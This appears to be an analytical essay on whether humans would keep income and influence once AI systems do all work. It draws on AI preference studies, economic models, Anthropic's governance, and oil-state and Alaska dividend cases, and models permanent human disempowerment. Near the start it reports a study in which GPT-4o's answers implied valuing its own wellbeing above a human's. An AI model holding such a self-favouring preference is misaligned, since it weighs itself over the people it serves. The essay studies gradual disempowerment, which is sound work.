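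Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average value, the model should choose each half the time, and its choice should become more predictable as the averages move apart. Larger models' answers fitted this pattern better, as if they had more consistent preferences. No developer would have asked for some of these preferences. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

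*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' apparent values often shift with trivial changes to a question's format, and that forcing a choice can create an apparent preference where a neutral option would reveal none. A model's answers about imaginary lives may also poorly predict what it would do as someone's agent. The tests are good evidence that training can leave models with leanings nobody intended, but much weaker evidence that models would act against people.

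Even a model that cares about its user may not help humans in general. An AI agent that serves a landlord faithfully will try to get a higher rent from his tenants. If the tenants have no agent, or a worse one, they will pay more.

A new round of training could remove a model's concern for people even if the developer wished nobody harm. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, asks in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) whether American companies will rethink some of their models' guardrails as they compete with Chinese rivals whose models have fewer. A developer would face the same pressure to weaken its model's concern for people if that concern lost it customers.

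### Humans own the capital

People could also do well without working if they owned the machines. Economists have tried to work out what would happen to wages and profits once AI could do every job.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power they require and assume that machines take over steadily harder ones. If there is a limit to how hard human tasks get, machines eventually do them all. Wages can rise at first, because there is more capital for each worker and the remaining human tasks are scarce. Wages then collapse, possibly before machines have taken over the last task. Workers who judged the future by their pay might therefore see no warning until quite late.

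Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, looks at what follows. Once computing power can do all the work that growth depends on, a worker can't earn much more than it would cost to have a computer do her job. If a machine can do it for $5 an hour, she earns about $5. In simplified form, labour's share of income is then

$$\text{labour's share} = \frac{H}{Q+H}$$

where *H* is the computing power that would reproduce all human work and *Q* is the computing power in the economy. If *Q* equals *H*, workers get half of all income. If *Q* grows to 99 times *H*, they get 1%. *Q* can keep growing for a long time while the number of people stays roughly the same, so labour's share approaches zero. Nearly everything goes to the owners of the computers.

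Whether AI-run systems favour humans depends on which humans own them. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorest half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel argue that inequality would grow much worse once machines could fully replace workers, because people with nothing to invest would have no wages to save from. They favour taxing capital, ideally in every country at once so that it can't move to avoid the tax.

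Humans as a whole could also slowly lose their share of capital while getting richer. Suppose that humans own 99% of all capital, AI-run firms with no human owners hold the other 1%, and all capital earns 10% a year. Humans spend half of their returns, so their wealth grows by 5% a year, while the firms reinvest everything and grow by 10%. After 99 years, humans would be about 125 times richer but would own only half of the capital. This would take less than 40 years if returns were 30%. The law currently doesn't generally let an AI system own property in its own name, so this slow loss could hardly begin without a change in that law or a way round it.

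Owners can also keep their income while losing control of what they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Such companies usually keep most of the votes for their founders. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the ordinary shares together carried 49.9% of the general vote, and a single share belonging to the founders' company carried 50.1%. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that their type of share has no vote on general matters.

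Human owners would stop benefiting if governments confiscated their capital, other owners' capital outgrew theirs, or managers they couldn't replace stopped paying them. Courts can prevent some of this, as long as they treat human owners the same as other owners.

### The same law protects everyone

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that people worry too much about the values of future AI systems and too little about law. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law To Values*, he asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for a place where they could prosper, with cheap goods, useful neighbours and protection from theft and violence, rather than choose by reading surveys of its people's values. A retired person wouldn't need the locals to value her skills, but she would still need the protection.

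Hanson suggests that humans could retire among robots in much the same way, because the robots would need law to keep the peace with each other. Suppose one AI-run firm lends money to another and takes a factory as security. The lender relies on courts to recognise who owns the factory. If the courts began to cancel humans' property rights, the lender could no longer be sure its own claim was safe. AI-run firms would therefore have a selfish reason to oppose robbing humans, even if humans were weak and the firms didn't care about them.

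This works fairly well among people today. A frail millionaire can live safely among stronger and poorer neighbours, few of whom love her. She is safe partly because they also expect to grow old, and most of them know they couldn't be sure of gaining from a general attack on property.

Lawmakers can, however, rewrite the rules to exclude one group and leave everyone else's rights alone. In 1913, California barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from owning farmland. Without naming them, the law mainly targeted Japanese immigrants, whom federal law did not allow to become citizens. Other landowners had little reason to fear for their own titles, and the state's property market carried on. The law lasted until California's supreme court struck it down in 1952.

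The line between humans and AI systems would be even easier to draw, and no AI system would have to worry that it might turn out to be human. Hanson could answer that AI systems will also be divided among themselves. Once lawmakers have stopped recognising one group as owners, an older model might fear that outdated models will be next. This fear would protect humans best if the AI systems varied enough that each expected to be in a minority some day. If most of them were copies of one model, as the two voters in the earlier example might have been, they would have little to fear from each other.

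People could also lose their property under laws that treat everyone alike. Suppose every landowner pays a yearly tax of 1% of what the land would sell for. If a data centre company would pay $50 million for the land under a widow's house, she owes $500,000 a year and has to sell. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns more generally that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. It adds that if AI systems draft and interpret the laws, people may find it hard to use their rights without help from AI.

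Shared law would stop protecting humans once AI systems no longer needed it themselves. They might set up their own arbitration, or write software that carries out agreements automatically. They could then cancel a human's property rights without losing anything.

### Organisations bind themselves to serve humanity

A company can also commit to serving humanity in its own rules. Anthropic has done so more elaborately than most, and going public forced it to describe the arrangement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

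The company doesn't think this duty is enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that the legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest but makes them directly accountable only to stockholders. So Anthropic created a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single special share, which has no expiry date and lets it elect four of the seven directors. The trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and choose new trustees themselves.

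The trustees have real power over who sits on the board, but much less over anything else. The registration statement gives them no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Their choice of directors is also limited, because a board committee can refuse the trust's choice for one of the four seats and put it to an employee vote, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026).

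Humanity can't enforce any of this. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance the three interests, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026, the threshold was about 22,500 shares. A pension fund could easily afford that many, but someone who had lost her job to Claude probably couldn't. Stockholders who sued would find it hard to win, because the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could have approved.

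People outside the company can't enforce the trust's own agreement either, which leaves enforcement to the people the trust exists to restrain. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a 2023 account of the arrangement by lawyers, who wrote that the company could enforce the agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough of its shares for long enough.

Those people can also change it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) set out how the agreement could be amended. The trustees could agree to a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the agreement without the trustees, and the required majority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful. *Anthropic's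 corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted just before the share sale that the agreement was still not public. The company's charter at that time gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, so any such mechanism had to be in the agreement.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely. But if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days, their special share disappears, and the trust would then matter more.

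The arrangement may be stronger in practice than this suggests. Founders who set up a trust to restrain themselves may well want it to work, and abolishing it would embarrass them. Trustees can also influence a company without a fight by choosing directors who share its purpose. Kreps thinks the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly. ABC News also reports that, according to experts, the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. It could therefore drift far from its purpose while its leaders sincerely believed they were still serving it.

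People outside Anthropic are in much the same position as the grandchildren who can't sue their trustees, except that this trust's founders are alive and can still change its terms. People outside the company would stop benefiting if the founders and employees changed their minds, if the trustees chose successors who cared less about the purpose, or if Anthropic lost its market to companies without that purpose.

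### Why arrangements last, and how losses spread

All of these causes could persist after the conditions that created them have gone, because arrangements are often hard to change. Social scientists call this path dependence. Paul Pierson, in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), explains it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same colour. The first draw raises that colour's share from a half to two-thirds, while the hundredth changes the share by less than one percentage point. By then the mix is nearly stable, though different early draws could easily have led to a different one.

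Real institutions become stable because people have paid for equipment, learned the rules and made plans that fit everyone else's. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauge, the width between the rails. Britain set a standard gauge by law in 1846, and the American Civil War helped to spread the same gauge in the United States. A railway company that preferred another gauge would have had to relay its tracks, and could then not have exchanged trains with its neighbours.

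Humans are likely to benefit a good deal from path dependence. Land registers, pensions and company law all assume that owners and beneficiaries are humans, or organisations that ultimately belong to humans. These arrangements can persist even if nobody is trying to favour humans. But AI could make them much easier to change, since it could redraft thousands of laws and contracts in an afternoon. Everyone would still have to agree to the changes, but agreement can come suddenly. In 1886, railways across the American South agreed to change their gauge, and they moved the rails on about 11,500 miles of track in two days.

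The opposite can also happen, with each loss of influence making the next one easier. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes companies that use their wealth to change laws and public opinion, then use the new laws to become wealthier. Attempts to help can make this worse. If AI takes people's jobs and the government replaces their wages, the payments help them for the moment. But people then depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes, which gives it leverage over them.

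How far this goes depends on how much of each loss carries over. Suppose people lose an amount *L* of influence, which leads them to lose a further fraction *k* of that amount, and so on:

$$L + kL + k^2L + \dots = \frac{L}{1-k} \quad \text{if } 0 \le k < 1$$

If people start by losing 10% of their influence and *k* is 0.5, they lose 20% in total. If *k* is 0.9, they lose all of it. Nobody has measured *k*, and it would surely change over time. But *k* is useful for stating the disagreement between *Gradual Disempowerment*, which predicts that losses in one area will cause large losses in others, and Jedlička, who expects people to notice the early losses and fight back. Their resistance would lower *k* and could even win back some of the lost influence.

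### Which causes humans still control

Of these causes, law depends most on continued human control. Legislators, judges and police officers are nearly all human, and in democracies most adults can vote for the people who write the rules. Legislators could, for example, forbid AI systems from owning property, or require a human judge in every case about a human's property. Humans would lose this control if AI systems took over enforcement and nobody could replace those systems.

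Owning capital gives people something to sell, and sometimes a vote, even if AI systems don't care about them. But ownership depends on courts to enforce it, and it does little for the many people who own almost nothing.

The purposes of organisations also depend on human decisions, but very few people make those decisions. Anthropic's seven founders, a few trustees and the company's employees can decide what happens to its promise to humanity. Other people can influence these decisions only indirectly, mostly through law or by taking their business elsewhere.

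The values of AI systems rank lower. Developers choose how to train a model, but the tests of models' preferences show that developers don't fully control what it learns. Their control will probably shrink if AI systems do more of the training and checking of new models.

The need for human workers, taxpayers and soldiers comes last, because nobody is in charge of it. Each firm or government that automates may only be trying to keep up with its competitors. Yet this need has probably benefited people more than the other four causes, and it still gives them leverage. They would do well to use it while it lasts, by striking and voting for laws that will protect them when nobody needs their work.

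## Evidence from people who receive income without being needed

Some governments already depend very little on their citizens' work or taxes because they are funded by oil revenue or savings from it. Saudi Arabia has given its citizens free medical care and cheap petrol without taxing their wages, and Alaska pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend. Both have also cut what they give, so it is possible to see what recipients could do about the cuts.

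### The intelligence curse

Some people who worry about AI think that countries that depend on it for their income would treat their citizens as many oil states do. They call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that is supposed to afflict countries rich in minerals.

Their first premise is that institutions look after people mainly because they need them. They add that only a few companies and states could afford to build AI able to do most jobs, and that the income from it would give those few much less reason to pay for schools, wages or welfare. We can test this against some evidence from the comparison with oil.

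Several differences between oil and AI make the argument gloomier. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries, staff its army and extract the oil, while AI and robots might do all of this. Oil, unlike AI, runs out, and its buyers may switch to other fuels, so a farsighted ruler has reason to prepare people for other work. Saudi Arabia has been trying to do this since 2016, and has drawn many more women into jobs along the way. Oil also has no aims, so some human always decides who gets the money, but AI systems might eventually decide that themselves.

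But if AI made food, medicine and housing much cheaper, looking after people would cost much less, and a weaker motive to do it might be enough.

Oil states have also treated their people very differently from one another. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. One explanation is that Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion and spent money on the public to prevent another. If so, Omanis got their clinics partly because they might have rebelled without them, which is closer to power than to luck.

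### Oil and democracy

Researchers have mostly tested a narrower claim, that oil makes governments less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross did this for 113 states between 1971 and 1997, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001). He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. Apart from some adjustments for the year, his equation was

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Regime}_{i,t} = a &+ b_1\,\text{Oil}_{i,t-5} + b_2\,\text{Minerals}_{i,t-5} + b_3 \log(\text{Income}_{i,t-5})\\
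&+ b_4\,\text{Islam}_i + b_5\,\text{OECD}_i + b_6\,\text{Regime}_{i,t-5}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *i* is the country and *t* the year. Oil is the value of fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, Islam is the Muslim share of the population, and OECD marks the rich industrial countries. Including each country's score from five years earlier lets the equation measure changes in how that country was governed. Ross estimated *b*₁ at −0.0346. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did in 1995, when fuel exports were about 45% of their GDP, would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports didn't.

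The same discovery would do more harm in a poor country. Suppose a country of 20 million people finds a field that produces $10 billion of oil a year. Ross's model predicts that after five years the country's score would fall by 0.93 if its income per person had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

Ross also tested possible explanations for the effect. A government with oil can leave people untaxed, who may then have less reason to demand a say in how it spends its money. It can also spend more on favours for its supporters, or on soldiers. When Ross took account of how much governments relied on ordinary taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Military spending accounted for about 6%. Taxation therefore seems to explain a fairly small part of the effect.

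Ross reported a weakness of the study in a footnote. Oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, such as a long history of monarchy. To account for such differences, Ross compared each country only with itself in other years, and the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used the same idea in a much larger challenge. With figures going back as far as 1800, they followed countries from before they had oil and found no general tendency for oil to hold back democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that in 45 of them, resources had either helped or made no difference.

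*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed these figures and concluded that both sides were partly right. Countries produced very little oil for most of the two centuries. As late as 1949, only four produced even $100 worth per person a year. From 1940 to 1980, countries above and below that level became democratic at almost the same rate, but after 1980 those below it did so more than twice as often. This time the effect of oil remained when each country was compared with itself. The paper also pointed out that countries without oil improved much more than the 53 countries did, so it isn't enough to ask whether the 53 improved.

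Andersen and Ross think that oil began to matter when governments took control of the money. Before the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. If this explanation is right, the effect depends on who collects the income. Profits from AI go first to companies, as oil profits once did. Even a well-meaning government that taxed those companies heavily to support its people would start to look like a post-1980 oil state.

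Researchers still disagree about the political effects of oil. Ross (2015) reviewed the literature and found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus on whether a political resource curse exists, but they agree that there is substantial evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last. Other critics think a series of events specific to the Middle East and North Africa produced what looks like a worldwide pattern.

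Guyana was a fragile democracy when ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015. Its ruling coalition lost a confidence vote in 2018, delayed the election until 2020, and then took five months to accept defeat. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) uses interviews, official records and measures of democracy, and attributes the crisis to ethnic division and a winner-take-all electoral system rather than oil. Guyana had similar crises long before it had oil. However, the oil money has only just arrived, and a slower effect on Guyana's politics could still appear.

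This research is somewhat reassuring for countries that are firmly democratic before they automate. The best-supported finding is that oil helps autocrats stay in power, and there is much less evidence that it brings down well-established democracies. Norway had been democratic for decades when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway's government never stopped needing workers and taxpayers, so we can't infer from its success how a democracy would fare if its government needed neither.

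### Saudi Arabia's untaxed citizens

Many Saudis were very comfortable, though a country's democracy score doesn't measure that. The state paid for their schooling and medical care, gave them interest-free home loans, and kept petrol, electricity and water cheap. About two-thirds of employed Saudis worked for the government, and Saudis paid no income tax on their wages. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, King Abdullah promised further benefits worth about $130 billion, including pay rises and new housing.

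Oil then fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. The government ran a deficit of about $98 billion in 2015, and at the end of that year it raised the price of the cheaper grade of petrol by two-thirds. In September 2016 it cut the allowances that topped up state employees' pay. In January 2018 it introduced a 5% value-added tax and sharply raised petrol prices again. When the pandemic lowered oil prices again in 2020, the government tripled the tax to 15%.

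Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament and bans political parties and public protests, but the government still reversed some of the cuts. It restored the allowances in April 2017 after people called online for demonstrations, though officials said the budget had improved. Within days of introducing the new tax in 2018, King Salman ordered an extra 1,000 riyals ($267) a month for state employees. Poorer households also received cash to help with higher prices.

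It is unclear why the king made these concessions. If he feared unrest, Saudis had some power, even though hardly any of them protested. If he acted out of kindness or because the money was available, they were lucky again. The relief was partial, since the government stopped the extra 1,000 riyals in June 2020, a month before the tax tripled, and the rate was still 15% five years later.

Oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, and in January 1988 the Saudi government announced an income tax on foreign workers. Many of them threatened to resign, and the government dropped the tax within days. The workers had no political rights and could stay only with the government's permission, but Saudi hospitals and companies couldn't run without them.

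### Alaska's dividend

Alaskans have the vote and the independent courts that Saudis lack. In 1976 they approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's royalties and some other mineral income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. In 1980 the legislature decided to distribute some of the fund's earnings. Its first plan would have paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court struck it down. In 1982 every eligible resident received the same $1,000.

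Residents have to apply, and must normally have lived in the state for the whole of the previous year. Otherwise they do nothing to earn the payment. State law sets out a formula for it, which in simplified form is

$$
\text{dividend} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.21 \times Y}{N}
$$

where *Y* is the fund's total net income over the last five years and *N* is the number of eligible people. In 2016 the formula called for about $1.36 billion, or an estimated $2,052 each.

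Jay Hammond, the governor who designed the fund, expected people who received the yearly dividend to stop politicians from raiding the savings or changing the formula. The Center for Global Development's *The Latest Oil-to-Cash Battleground* (2016) notes that this prediction held for 34 years, and that people who favoured similar payments elsewhere had taken it as a lesson.

Then the price of oil fell, and the state faced a deficit of about $4 billion. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of the money for dividends, which left each resident with $1,022. Walker wanted to use some of the fund's income for public services, and argued that the dividend would otherwise disappear within four years. Legislators had been reluctant to change the popular dividend. "They can blame me," Walker said, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Is it legal for Gov. Walker to shrink Permanent Fund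 dividends?* (2016). Legislators could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority, but they never voted on it. The money available for dividends had stayed high even as oil revenue fell, because the dividend formula depends on investment returns, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Gov. Walker's veto cuts Alaska Permanent Fund dividends to $1,022* (2016).

Some Alaskans responded by trying to remove Walker from office, according to Ballotpedia's *Bill Walker recall, Alaska (2016)*, but he served out his term. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature permanently set aside the fund's income for dividends and protect it from a veto.

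The state's supreme court disagreed in August 2017. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, Justice Winfree (2017) explained that Alaska's constitution generally forbids reserving public revenue for a particular purpose, and that the 1976 exception covered money going into the fund, not income coming out. The dividend therefore had to compete for money every year like any other state programme. Wielechowski complained that the governor and the legislature could now ignore a law that required them to pay, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*. The formula remains in law, but legislators have set the amount ever since.

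| Year | What residents might have received | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2,052 under the formula | $1,022 |
| 2017 | about $2,350 under the formula | $1,100 |
| 2025 | about $3,900 under the governor's budget | $1,000 |

The figure for the 2017 formula comes from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017). By then residents had lost in court, but they could still vote. Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in October 2018, and Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised full dividends. They re-elected him in 2022. Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund dividend is $1,702* reports that the payment was $3,284 that year but fell to $1,702 in 2024, when the state House also rejected an amendment that would have guaranteed the dividend. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports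 that the 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation.

In 2026 Alaska's legislature again approved a Permanent Fund dividend of $1,000, plus $200 to help with energy costs, for nearly 600,000 people (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). An Anchorage financial adviser recommended spending a third of the money, saving a third and splurging the rest (White, *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check*, 2026).

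### Why voters did not restore it

Alaska's voters twice elected a governor who promised full dividends and still didn't get them. Part of the reason is that the fund now also pays for state operations. *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (Brooks, 2025) reports that it covers 50% to 60% of them in an ordinary year, more than oil does. Alaskans also pay no state income tax or general sales tax. Dividends and public services have to share a yearly withdrawal, which Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Celebrates 50 Years of the Fund* puts at 5% of the fund's average value over five years.

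With a fund of about $83 billion, that comes to roughly $4 billion a year. Paying 600,000 people a dividend of $3,900 each would take $2.3 billion of it, whereas paying them $1,000 each takes $0.6 billion. A voter who wants a bigger dividend may also want her children's school to stay open and to pay no income tax, and she elects legislators as well as a governor. The small dividend could therefore be roughly what voters as a whole preferred once they had to choose, so it is weak evidence that they were powerless.

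Alaskans' votes also seem to have mattered. Brooks found that since 2020 legislators had approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, and the 2026 payment fits this pattern if it includes the energy money. The state still pays the dividend ten years after Walker's veto. Like British farmers, Alaskans had enough power to keep part of a benefit they had once received in full without having to fight for it.

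They have more control over the fund itself. Legislators can spend its earnings, but they can't spend the principal unless voters approve a constitutional amendment. In 1976, voters protected the principal but left the payments to ordinary politics. That may have been a mistake, and a country that set up a fund to share the profits of AI could repeat it. A guaranteed payment would be harder to cut, but it would also leave less for everything else when money was short.

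### From oil money to AI money

The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much difference the right to vote made. One is an absolute monarchy of tens of millions that subsidised much of its citizens' lives, and the other is an American state with a small population, whose dividend supplements people's wages. Both governments cut what they gave when oil revenue fell, and the recipients got only some of it back. Alaska alone disproves the idea that a payment is safe once everyone receives it and can vote, but it doesn't show how often such payments are cut.

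People supported by an AI-run economy might fight harder than Alaskans did, because they would stand to lose much more than a month's rent. They would also have fewer ways to fight. Alaska still needs nurses, teachers and fishing crews, and most of the people who lost half a dividend in 2016 kept their wages. Saudi Arabia's rulers still needed soldiers and officials. Walker and King Salman also had reason to fear the people they had disappointed. The AI systems that ran an economy might have nothing comparable to lose, unless humans could still replace them.

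The foreign workers of 1988 had no vote and no right to stay, but they won more quickly and completely than any of these citizens by threatening to stop work. That threat would have no force if AI could do their jobs.

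## How secure a benefit is when its holders cannot restore it

A benefit can be secure in the sense that it will probably continue, or in the sense that its holders could restore it if it were cut. In 2015, an Alaskan had good reason to expect her next dividend, because the state had paid it in full for 34 years. But she couldn't infer from that record whether residents could reverse a cut, and since 2016 they have struggled to restore what they lost.

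### Luck that small changes leave alone

According to a leading philosophical theory, the modal account, an event is lucky if it happened but could easily not have happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* sets out Duncan Pritchard's version, which uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been. In this version, a lucky event occurs in the actual world but not in a wide range of worlds that differ from it only slightly and share the relevant starting conditions. A woman who wins a fair lottery is lucky because the same ticket would have lost if one ball had bounced differently.

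Systematic luck is nearly the reverse. The wheat farmer still receives her guaranteed price for whatever she sells if she oversleeps on market day, quarrels with her MP or gets rain a week late. She loses it only if somebody changes the law. Pritchard would call her fortunate rather than lucky, just as he would a person in good health. Other philosophers reject this distinction because English speakers use the two words interchangeably.

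Nicholas Rescher proposed a formula in which luck grows as an event becomes less likely:

$$\text{luck} = \text{value to the person} \times (1 - \text{probability})$$

By Rescher's measure, someone who wins $1,000 on a one-in-a-hundred chance has $990 worth of luck, and someone who receives a $1,000 dividend that was 99% certain has $10 worth. By Barry's definition, the dividend involves far more luck than the win, because its recipient was almost certain to get it without trying. If the dividend were completely certain, it would be entirely luck by Barry's definition but would involve no luck by Rescher's.

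Levy (2019), in *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck*, allows for both kinds of luck. What he calls "nonchancy" luck need not be fragile. It is something significant that a person doesn't directly control and that is fairly uncommon in the group we compare her with. The wheat farmer, whose prices are guaranteed, has it compared with shopkeepers, who have no such guarantee. If AI systems looked after every human equally well, everyone might have this luck compared with their great-grandparents, but not compared with their neighbours.

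Levy also points out that a trait can be stable across one set of possible worlds and fragile across another. An Alaskan's dividend was stable across the worlds in which she changed jobs, moved from Anchorage to Juneau or forgot to vote, but fragile across those in which the oil price fell and the state ran short of money.

A benefit can become easier to lose while it continues as before. In 2013, when oil was over $100 a barrel, a great deal would have had to change before a governor cut Alaska's dividend. By early 2016, the governor only had to decide to cut it. Residents could not have seen this change from their 2015 dividend, which was paid in full.

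Whether people are lucky to have a benefit may depend partly on how much they have to lose. Levy thinks that the more an event matters to someone, the fewer nearby possible worlds it has to fail in before we call it lucky. A person who survives one round of Russian roulette is lucky, even though five of the six chambers were empty, while a poker player who wins a dollar at the same odds isn't particularly lucky. By this standard, people who got their whole income from AI-run firms could be lucky to receive it even if very little threatened it. E. J. Coffman objects that we would then be lucky every time we survived a flight, but perhaps we are slightly lucky when we do.

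### Lapse and repair

A simple model can show how much the ability to restore a benefit is worth. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that a benefit lapses with probability λ each year and nobody can restore it. The probability that it survives *n* years is then

$$(1-\lambda)^n$$

If λ is 1%, the benefit has about a 61% chance of surviving for 50 years and a 37% chance of surviving for 100. After 69 years, it is more likely to be gone than not.

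Now suppose that its holders can fight back, and that in any year after a lapse they restore the benefit with probability *r*. In the long run, lapses and repairs have to balance. If *p* is the share of years in which people have the benefit, then

$$p\lambda = (1-p)r, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{r}{r+\lambda}$$

With λ at 1% and *r* at 50%, people who can restore the benefit have it about 98% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 37%, which was the chance of a century without any lapse. Over the first 100 years, people who can't restore the benefit have it for an average of 63 years, compared with about 98 for people who can.

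| Chance of a lapse each year | No lapse in 50 years | No lapse in 100 years | Long-run share of time with the benefit, if holders restore it with probability 50% a year | The same, with probability 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| 1% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 98.0% | 83.3% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 90.9% | 50.0% |

Even a weak ability to restore a benefit helps a lot when lapses are common. If favour has a 5% chance of lapsing each year, and people have only a 5% chance each year of getting it back, they have it half the time in the long run. Without that ability, they would almost certainly lose it for good within a century.

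People who want to restore a benefit have to notice that it has lapsed, agree to act together, and then succeed. If the probabilities of these steps are 90%, 70% and 80%, their chance of restoring it, *r*, is about 50%. For years, the residents of Gary did not get past the second step, agreeing to act. Others might not even notice the lapse. Coffman imagines someone living in an underground facility who doesn't know that it runs on solar power and has forgotten about sunrises. If the lights went out, she wouldn't know where to start. A pilot who watches the instruments while the autopilot flies is much better placed, because she can take over.

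### What a good record can prove

The top row of the table suggests a strong argument against insisting on the ability to restore a benefit. If the chance of favour lapsing is only 0.01% a year, people who could never restore the benefit still have a 99% chance of keeping it for a century. That is slightly better than having it 98% of the time and fighting to get it back. A sensible person might well prefer a very reliable guardian to the ability to defend herself, if she knew how reliable the guardian was.

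Even decades without a lapse can't show the holder of a benefit that the yearly risk of one is very low. After *n* years without a lapse, the usual statistical test rules out only yearly rates above roughly 3/*n*, because such rates would have given that record less than a 5% chance. Alaska's 34 full dividends ruled out rates above about 8% a year. Ruling out rates above 0.01% would take about 30,000 years without a lapse.

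Many systems could supply the evidence sooner if they could fail independently. A thousand such cities with 30 good years each would have 30,000 good years between them. But if copies of one model run all the cities, they might all fail in the same week, and the thousand records would provide little more evidence than one. The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but some causes of favour, such as employers' need for workers, will probably weaken as AI improves.

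Knowing why a system favours people would be better evidence. An engineer can say that a bridge should stand for a century without waiting to see, because she understands steel and traffic. Nobody understands the motives of AI systems nearly as well, and a small doubt about a theory of those motives can matter more than the rate of failure it predicts. Suppose a woman has a theory that favour has a 0.01% chance of lapsing each year, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the rate is really 5%. Her chance of a century without a lapse is then about 89%. Even if her theory predicted a rate of zero, that chance would rise only to about 90%.

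### When a loss becomes permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, also makes the ability to restore what people have lost central to its definition of permanent human disempowerment. Humanity must have lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and have no realistic means of restoring it. Just as a patient under anaesthetic regains her say over her body when she wakes up, people can recover from a temporary loss of control, so the definition excludes dependence, temporary delegation and limited interruptions of control.

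The definition concerns influence and does not directly cover benefits. People could meet it while still receiving every benefit on time, much as the woman who lost her vote still got her way in nine decisions out of ten. British farmers lost part of a benefit even though they were far from meeting the definition.

In the model, the risk of permanent loss comes mostly from lapses that also destroy people's ability to respond. Suppose that favour lapses with probability 1% a year and that one lapse in ten leaves people unable to restore it, perhaps because the courts stop hearing their cases. The chance of a permanent loss is then about 0.1% a year, or a little under 10% over a century. Halving the share of lapses that leave people unable to respond would reduce this risk as much as halving the number of lapses, and it may be easier. For example, a country could keep some human judges, and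 some engineers who can run the power grid without AI.

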